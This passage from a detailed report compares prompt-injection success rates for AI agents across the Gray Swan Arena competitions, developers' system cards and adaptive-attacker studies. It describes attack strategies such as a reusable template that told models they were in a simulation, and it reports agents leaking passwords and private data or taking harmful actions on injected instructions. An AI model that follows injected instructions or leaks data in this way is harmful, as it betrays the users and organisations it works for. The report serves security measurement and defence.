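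In other examples, the agent opens a garage door, cancels a medical appointment or approves a code change it should have reviewed. No data leaves the system in these cases, so the overall rates could be higher or lower than the rates for exfiltration alone. Earlier experiments found that models often protected passwords but gave away addresses and account balances, so the exfiltration rate probably depends on what data the attacker asks for. Gray Swan has published the scenarios and the judging system, which other researchers could use to measure exfiltration separately.

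The harmful actions in the competition also resembled the agent's assigned work. For example, an agent sorting email received an injection about email. This made the attacks harder to recognise than unrelated requests. Rahman and Kim's rewordings had a similar effect by presenting a leak as a routine technical step. Dziemian and colleagues did not vary how closely the harmful actions resembled the assigned work, so they could not tell how much the resemblance helped the attackers.

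### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the researchers reran the 2,679 attacks in the table to test how well they transferred to other models. They used the original 13 models, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. Models that can't process images received only 2,449 of the attacks.

In the rerun, the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 53% of the time, on Nova 1 Premier 51%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and on Opus 4.5 2.5%. These rates are far higher than the competition's because every attack had already worked on at least one model, in some cases the same model it was rerun on. At least half of the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus worked on it again, accounting for about a third of its failures in the rerun. Attacks that had worked on other models worked on Opus less than 2% of the time.

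Gemini 3 Pro failed in 16% of cases, far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none had been chosen for succeeding against Gemini 3 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked again, excluding them would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate only to about 37%.

Transfer was lopsided. The next table groups the attacks by the model they had originally beaten.

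| Model originally beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that beat the most robust model had a good chance of working on any of the others, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the attacks on Opus exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, and that simpler tricks are enough for weaker models. One good attack could therefore work on many companies' agents, even if the criminal using it didn't know which model each agent used.

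That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. The Opus attacks come only from scenarios in which Opus failed, and those may have been easier to attack on every model. The attacks on Qwen3 VL come from at least 31 scenarios, which probably include harder ones. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show how much of the difference is due to the attacks themselves. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next, so an attack that beat Opus may already have beaten several weaker models and would be expected to succeed on them again. There are also only 44 Opus attacks, so each one shifts their transfer rate by more than two percentage points.

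Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50% of the attacks in the 2025 challenge also worked on other models.

### One template, nine models

Attacks that contestants reused almost word for word give more direct evidence of a shared weakness. The researchers grouped successful attacks by the similarity of their text and found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks by one contestant, which worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The contestant told the model that it was inside a simulation and presented the attack instructions as the simulation's controls.

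A contestant could adapt this template to a new scenario by changing a few words. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time contestants discovered such templates. This fits the role-confusion experiments of Ye and colleagues, in which models identified the speaker more by how a text sounded than by its label. A developer can train a model to recognise one template, but an attacker could still exploit the same weakness with a different story.

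The United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, helped design the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise suggests that the reusable attacks may exploit weaknesses in instruction-following that the models share, but this is not independent confirmation because CAISI staff co-wrote the competition paper. CAISI also cites its earlier evaluation, which found that attackers could trick DeepSeek's models into sending out users' login credentials more easily than leading American models. That finding is specifically about exfiltration, and it is consistent with the competition, in which DeepSeek V3.1 was among the easier targets.

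The researchers also used language models to sort all attempts into 27 strategies. Average success rates ranged from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Success rates varied less between strategies than between models. The result for imitated reasoning may not hold for models that reason at length before answering, because the organisers had turned this reasoning off in most of them.

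### Are more capable models safer?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the competition and had the highest failure rate. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, tended to fail slightly less often, but with 13 models, the correlation of −0.31 could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3).

Thirteen models are also too few to rule out a moderately strong link. Within some families, the more capable model did better. Opus outperformed Sonnet, which outperformed Haiku, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite outperformed the less capable Nova 1 Premier. This pattern did not hold across families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but Gemini's failure rate was nearly twice Kimi's.

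Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance to injections more than its general ability does. The competition compared finished models without varying their training, so it can't show which training methods helped. Its results do mean that buyers can't infer from a model's high scores on other tests that it will resist injections. Extended reasoning may help a little. In the rerun, Kimi K2 failed in 30% of cases with it and 35% without, but the researchers tested this on only one model.

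The rerun also showed that a single trial is unreliable, because many attacks that had worked during the competition failed when repeated on the same model. The competition was too large to run each attack several times, so small differences between models, such as Sonnet's 1.0% and Haiku's 1.3%, deserve little weight.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. According to the report, the harms contestants tried to cause included private data exfiltration, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments.

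The next contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that Gray Swan released new attack scenarios each week until 2 November. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, contestants attacked models in the harnesses that real products use. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public site now have safeguards around them. Results from this contest should therefore be a better measure of how vulnerable products are than the 2025 rates, but a lower rate would not show that the models themselves had improved.

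Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A fall in success rates between rounds could partly reflect a shortage of skilled attackers.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 competitions since September 2024, covering 147 models. In the newest, Hazard Hunt, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. The range was similar in the 2025 competition. But Gray Swan's Arena hosts jailbreaking as well as prompt injection, and Hazard Hunt's results may include both, so they can't be used to judge whether injection has become harder.

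After the 2025 round, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open models, to help them train defences. It gave the full set to the British and American institutes. Developers now report scores on a benchmark derived from the Arena when they release models. Those that trained on earlier attacks may do better against similar ones than developers that received no data.

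## What do developers report about their own models?

When Anthropic and OpenAI release a model, they publish a system card, a document that reports their tests of the model, including success rates for prompt injection. On nearly the same test, an attacker with 15 tries had a 4.8% chance of success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and an 8.5% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers can test a model before release and turn their own safeguards on and off, which outsiders usually can't do. But they also choose the tests. Their rates, like the Arena's, combine several kinds of harm.

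### Anthropic's benchmark of reused attacks

Anthropic sells several lines of Claude models. Within a generation, Opus is more capable than Sonnet, and Fable more capable than Opus. Mythos is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply to use it.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools, and reuses attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across the target models. These attacks aimed at private data exfiltration and the other harms from the Arena's 2026 rounds.

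The main result is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts (the attempt budget, or k). With 15 attempts, that chance was 2.0% against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, about the same as for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

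A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, Sol's rate would have risen to about 38% over 15 attempts. The measured rate was about half that, so the successes must have clustered in scenarios where Sol was weak. A company whose agents do that kind of work would face a higher risk than the average.

Anthropic notes that it tested Claude without additional safeguards but reached other developers' models through their public interfaces, which may include some. Any such safeguards would have helped the other models, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic also notes that contestants had attacked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition that supplied the benchmark. Some of the attacks were therefore developed against that model, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

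Anthropic also gives the usual warning about fixed sets of attacks, and none of these 1,130 was written to target Opus 5. Claude did worse on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

### An automated attacker for coding agents

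Anthropic tested Opus 5 against adaptive attacks using Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained it against earlier models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against the new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario.

With extended thinking on, which lets the model reason at length before acting, about 45 of 8,000 attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.56%). The successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker who could keep trying would have got through in about a third of them. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, spread over 23 scenarios.

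Anthropic then turned on its prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The attack success rate for Opus 5 fell to 0.18%, with successes in 4 of 40 scenarios. Small differences between rates this low mean little. With the probes on, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in a slightly smaller share of attempts but in more scenarios, 11 instead of 8.

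A similar test of computer use had 14 scenarios. Opus 5 failed in one scenario and in 0.54% of all attempts, while Opus 4.8 failed in seven scenarios and in 7.14% of all attempts.

Anthropic considers these tests easier for the attacker than real life, where an attacker doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with every try. The coding test is harder for the attacker in one respect, because Shade had practised on older models and not on Opus 5. A live bug bounty, which pays people to attack the latest model directly, would have filled that gap. Anthropic reported results from one in earlier cards but was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 in July.

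### The browser result

Anthropic's most widely noticed result came from its own browser test. The company placed attacks by professional testers in 129 simulated web environments and ran the models in Claude Cowork. It tried each attack ten times, and a program in the environment checked whether the attack succeeded.

Anthropic compared the models without safeguards to the same models in auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines the probes, which check the model's inputs, with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table gives the results with extended thinking.

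| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, out of 129 | Attempts that succeeded in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |

Without safeguards, the failure rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, which shows the improvement in the model itself. The zero in the last column led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the safeguards in auto mode also brought Opus 4.8 close to zero.

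No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but attacks could still succeed in up to 2.8% of similar ones. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but users can work without auto mode. Anthropic published no browser attack success rate for this common set-up, in which the probes run alone.

As in the 2025 competition, more capable models were not reliably more resistant to prompt injection. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed eight times as often as the less capable Opus 5. Sonnet 5, the least capable of the new generation, did best.

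### Fallbacks and a stronger attacker

In September 2026, Anthropic changed how it tests for prompt injection in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Its products have classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity or biology. When a classifier blocks a request to a new model, the product can send it to an older one, often Opus 4.8. Anthropic now includes these fallbacks in its injection tests and requires outside testers to leave the classifiers on. The results are closer to what customers get, but outsiders can no longer measure the new model by itself.

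Coding results were much worse when a safeguard passed requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Against the same Shade attacker in the same 40 scenarios, these fallbacks raised Opus 5's attack success rate from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios with failures from 13 to 27. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, whose overall rate was 9.26%. The safeguard is meant to stop hackers from misusing the model, but it also left ordinary programmers with a model that injections could fool more easily. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

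None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier had let those requests through, and they may have contained milder attacks than the rest, so the result doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the others.

Gray Swan had also built a stronger version of Shade, with longer training and more varied attacks. The next table compares the two attackers, with fallbacks included and extended thinking on.

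| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in nine out of ten attempts. Even with the probes on, it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Some of these attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself rather than through a fallback. Fable 5.1 was more resistant. Every successful attack on it came through a fallback, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests it answered directly.

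Anthropic describes the stronger Shade as a stress test because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used for scoring, but still plans to make it its main coding benchmark. The two columns for Opus 5 show that the July rate of 0.56% was a poor guide to the model's limits, since a better attacker achieved a very high rate on the same scenarios.

The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan found that the Claude 5 models had used thinking in earlier test runs labelled "without thinking". In July, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 without thinking failed in 0.39% of computer-use attempts in one scenario. The September card reports a rate of 3.57% across four scenarios. With thinking on, the September rate was 0.18%, so turning it off appears to make Opus 5 easier to attack when it controls a computer.

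In a revised browser test with 110 environments, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and never in auto mode. Testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then replayed them on the newer models, so the test doesn't measure what a skilled attacker would achieve by working on Fable 5.1 directly.

### Anthropic's newest models

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is more guarded. It rates Opus 5.5 "similarly or better" on every injection test, but says the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

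Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card again has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.1's rates aren't a reliable guide to Fable 5.2's, because results have changed sharply between Anthropic's releases, and not always for the better.

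### OpenAI's two kinds of test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, reports an internal test and one by Gray Swan. The internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect injection attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks.

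These rates are averages per query, so they don't show how often an attacker would succeed given repeated attempts. A rate of 0.21% could come from rare failures across all scenarios or frequent failures in a few. Anthropic also counts the scenarios with at least one successful attack, which helps distinguish between the two.

Training and testing with the same kind of attacker can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI took half the prompts for its jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe a similar separation for its injection tests. It has also dropped two older tests, including one on connectors to outside services, because recent models score too well on them.

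Gray Swan's test is the better check because OpenAI did not write the attacks. It used 1,810 attacks from the Arena's rounds in early 2026, again on coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario and safeguards on, the attacker's chance of success was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra is much more resistant than its predecessor on both tests, but attacks are far more likely to succeed in the external test than a reader would expect from the 99.79% figure.

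#### A "data exfiltration" rate without an attacker

OpenAI also reports a data exfiltration rate from a test that does not measure prompt injection. The agent worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications, where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions gave it chances to make mistakes. Astra sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.3% of cases, and Sol did so in 14.1%.

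OpenAI then gave the models its default confirmation policy for users, which tells an agent when to stop and ask for approval. Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. Evidently, an agent can send out private data even when nobody is trying to steal it. The policy may help against injections, but this test doesn't measure how much.

In another test, closer to an exfiltration attack, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board urged it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

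OpenAI classifies this test as communication between agents, although the posts are a form of indirect prompt injection. The 52% figure counts other misbehaviour as well as leaks. OpenAI also revised the test repeatedly to bring out the behaviour, so the rate doesn't estimate how often Sol would fail in normal use.

### Where 8.5% and 4.8% come from

Opus 5's rate of 2.0% on the July benchmark is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because the two figures come from different sets of attacks. By September, Gray Swan had added attacks from later rounds, and Anthropic reported results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's rate on this larger set was 4.8%. The next table gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts on the smaller and larger sets.

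| Model | Smaller set (1,130 attacks) | Larger set (about 1,800 attacks) | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not reported | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Not reported | Anthropic |
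| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | Anthropic (smaller set), OpenAI (larger set) |

The rates for both Opus 5 and Sol rose on the larger set, which suggests that the added attacks were harder to resist. Anthropic had also begun to include fallbacks in the set-up, which may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic found no sign that the fallbacks weakened Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, though it did find such signs in the Shade coding test.

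The fair comparison is therefore between Opus 5's 4.8% and Astra's 8.5%. Both rates are for 15 attempts and use attacks from the first two quarters' competitions, though OpenAI's set has six more attacks. OpenAI tested with its safeguards on, while Anthropic turned off those specific to prompt injection and left on its cybersecurity and biology classifiers. That difference should have favoured Astra, so it doesn't explain Opus 5's lower rate.

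However, the whole difference between Opus 5 and Astra could come from two scenarios. If each of the 37 scenarios counts equally, one in which attacks always succeed adds 2.7 percentage points to a model's average. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Most successes against it were in computer use, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with other tools.

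The stronger Shade attacker's 90.93% rate against Opus 5 does not show that Opus 5 is weaker than Astra, because OpenAI did not report how Astra fares against that attacker. Comparing headline rates from different cards can make a developer that publishes the results of a severe test look less safe than one that doesn't run it.

### Google, Meta, xAI and a newcomer

VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures in early 2026 and found that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack rates. Customers can't judge how much risk remains from a relative improvement alone, because a model that fails half as often as its predecessor might have gone from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%.

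Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, released that February, gives absolute attack success rates by environment, showing a difference that a single average would hide. VentureBeat reports that the model withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it controlled a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

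The figures for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark in the table of Gray Swan results come from Anthropic, a competitor. Gray Swan ran the later benchmark, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. Anthropic now leaves out models that contestants attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes some older models that companies may still use.

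The clearest figures for xAI come from outside researchers. The figures from PromptArmor's office-task test can't be compared with the 15-attempt rates in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards.

Reflection AI, a newer developer, names the Arena's rounds in its Beam report. This is useful because the set of attacks keeps changing, and one version change more than doubled Opus 5's rate. The October 2026 contest, which Reflection helped fund, should let developers with very different records report results on the same set of attacks.

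### What the detailed cards disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both list private data exfiltration among the harms in Gray Swan's benchmark, but they publish only one combined rate for all the harms. The table compares the three cards with the most detailed injection results.

| | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent types tested** | Coding, computer use, browser and other tools | Coding, computer use, browser and other tools | Coding, computer use and other tools |
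| **Attempt budget** | 1, 10 and 15 for reused attacks; 200 for Shade; 10 for the browser | 1, 10 and 15 for reused attacks; 200 for Shade; 10 for the browser | 1, 10 and 15 for reused attacks; average per query in the internal test |
| **Safeguards** | Off for reused attacks; both on and off in the other tests | Injection safeguards off for reused attacks, both on and off in the other tests; cybersecurity and biology classifiers always on | On for reused attacks; not stated for the internal test |
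| **Outside tester** | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |
| **Separate rate for exfiltration by injection** | No | No | No; the "data exfiltration" rate covers leaks without an attacker |

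## Why do success rates for the same model differ so much?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more than a dozen success rates for attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8, ranging from 0.08% to 31.5% of attempts. In one test, the attacker got through at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. These figures can all be correct because a success rate depends on how the tester counts, how persistent and skilled the attacker is, and which software and settings surround the model.

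### What the successes are divided by

For the 2025 Arena competition, Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by only the 67,634 attempts that contestants submitted for judging gives 12.8%.

The second figure is higher because contestants had already discarded most of their failures. That figure mainly reflects how well they could recognise a success, so the first figure better measures how well the models resisted the attacks.

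Other tests count scenarios or goals instead of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a common version, in which a goal counts as a success if any of up to K responses passes the judge:

success rate = goals with at least one success ÷ all goals

The unit used to calculate the rate makes a large difference for a resistant model. In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, 2.5% of replayed attacks and 35% of scenarios.

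### How many tries the attacker gets

Suppose every try has the same chance p of succeeding, and no try affects another. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who gets 90 tries will succeed at least once about 60% of the time, even though the model is no weaker on the last try than on the first.

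Measured rates are often lower than this formula predicts. In the Gray Swan benchmark results in Anthropic's card, GPT-5.6 Sol had a single-attempt attack success rate of 3.1%. The formula therefore predicts about 38% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

This happens when a model's weakness is concentrated in some scenarios. If Sol resisted every attack in 22 of the 28 scenarios and gave way to 14.5% of attempts in the other six, its average for a single attempt would still be 3.1%. At least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 90% of the time in the six weak scenarios and never in the rest, for an average of 19%. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but as long as each scenario's p stays constant, any unevenness between scenarios lowers the success rate over fifteen attempts. This is because extra attempts add little in scenarios where the attacker has probably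 succeeded already and nothing in those where the model resists every attack.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), a paper on jailbreaking, describes this unevenness with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. If the attacker picks a new random target for every try, the chance that all N tries fail is (β/(α + β))^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. If the attacker keeps trying the same target, that chance eventually shrinks only in proportion to N^−α, which is much slower.

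A Beta distribution with α of about 0.15 and β of about 4.6 fits both of Sol's published rates. It gives a success rate of about 37% after 100 attempts, while the simple formula gives 96%. Two data points can't confirm the Beta curve, but the gap shows that extrapolating from a single-attempt rate is risky.

Claude Opus 5's result in computer use is an extreme example of risk varying by scenario. Attacks succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, and all of the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. If the risk had been even, 200 attempts at each scenario would have succeeded at least once in about two-thirds of them. For a customer whose work resembles the one scenario where attacks succeeded, the relevant rate is about 7.5% per attempt.

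Attacks given the same number of tries can also differ in effort. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that some attacks use other models or heavy computation to prepare each try, so 15 of those tries can take far more effort than 15 typed by hand.

### Attackers that learn from failure

The formula also assumes that an attacker learns nothing from a failed try. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested what happens when the attacker does learn. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another, and themselves, in 21 scenarios. Eleven involved indirect injection, and in six the attacker tried to extract private data. In the rest, the attacker had other goals, such as getting a reviewer to approve vulnerable code.

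Each pairing of attacker and defender played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests. A contest lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the attacker's first success. After each round, the attacker received the defender's reply and feedback from the scoring program, and could change its approach. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds. It also had no tools, so a leak meant that its reply contained a made-up secret.

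The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have found all three models almost immune. Success rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Opus up to round 10 and slightly worse by round 15, though chance could easily explain the final gap (p = 0.57).

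Some of the rise would have happened without learning, because the attacker had more tries. In a separate experiment on three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave all attackers 15 tries per contest, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. The attackers with this memory won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference between 11 wins and none is still far larger than chance would produce.

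Changing only an attack's wording moved gpt-4o's leak rate from 0 to 100% in Rahman and Kim's experiments. An attacker that learns from its attempts can search for wording that works, but a benchmark that replays a fixed set of attacks doesn't allow that search.

Success rates also depend on which model the replayed attacks were developed against. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times each against every model. The sequences worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally succeeded against and 12% of the time on the other two. Против Opus, replays succeeded 44% of the time when the attacks had been developed against Opus, but only 2.7% of the time when they had been developed against GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Testing a model only on attacks developed against other models can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

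The attacking model affected the results about as much as the defending one. Opus won 16.8% of its contests as an attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. A model may attack poorly because it lacks skill or because its safety training makes it refuse to write attacks. Either would make the defender look stronger.

Giving the defender memory had the opposite effect. In another set of contests, attackers won 57% when the defender started afresh each round and 31% when it remembered earlier rounds. When the researchers also told the attackers that the defender would remember, the rate fell to 15%. An assistant that handles each incoming email in a new session may therefore be more vulnerable to repeated attacks than one that remembers earlier attempts.

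### The best average and the worst leak

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate in these contests, but it did worst on the scenario closest to data theft, in which the attacker tried to extract a previous user's password from a coding assistant's context. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 9 of 15 contests, and against GPT-5.4 and Gemini in one each.

Because fifteen contests is a small sample, Jain and colleagues ran the scenario again with 60 per defender. Opus leaked the password in 30, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In a later run with Opus as the only attacker, Opus leaked it in 38, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. The researchers had chosen this scenario for more testing because the first gap between the models was so large, but the gap persisted. In one contest, Opus declined to share another user's credentials and then printed the password in full as an example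 in a technical explanation.

Gemini was instead vulnerable to false review scores in an author's reply to reviewers, which led it to accept a paper it should have rejected in 26 of 60 contests. Opus never did so. On average, attacks succeeded twice as often against Gemini as against Opus, but Gemini would have been the better choice for keeping that password secret.

The two weaknesses also responded differently when the researchers added a paragraph to the prompt telling the defender to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the paragraph cut the attackers' wins from 110 to 70 out of 270. It stopped the false-score attack completely, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

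Even the overall ranking depended on the scoring rule. The main rule counted specific violations but, in most of the private-data scenarios, did not count a secret that appeared inside a refusal. Under a broader rule that counted protected text anywhere in the reply, attackers won 15.2% of contests against Opus, 10.8% against GPT-5.4 and 22.2% against Gemini, which puts Opus behind GPT-5.4.

Neither rule is clearly right. A secret inside a refusal has still leaked, but in some of the extra cases the model only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

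### Three tests, three rankings of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes an older test of injections in search results and function calls. In August the company added results for GPT-Red, its automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the rates for GPT-Red's indirect attacks. The table compares both tests with the Gray Swan results in Anthropic's card. Lower numbers are better throughout.

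| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| OpenAI's search and function-calling test | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Luna is the safest of the three models on GPT-Red, where Sol is the weakest, but Luna is the weakest on the other two tests and Sol is the safest on the last. A company that read only the GPT-Red results could choose Luna for its resistance to injection, even though attackers on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol.

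The difference in attempt budget probably doesn't explain the reversal. Luna's attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 independent attempts implies an average single-attempt rate of at least 3.8% on the Gray Swan benchmark. Sol's was 3.1%, so Luna would be the weaker of the two on a single attempt as well.

A likelier cause is how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says the company developed the attacker by having it compete against models that learned to resist it, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The GPT-Red test therefore partly measures how well each version learned to resist that particular attacker. A small model might learn this as well as a large one and still be worse at resisting attacks that people devised for other models. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The three GPT-Red rates also lie within one percentage point of each other, so that ranking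 is less certain than Gray Swan's.

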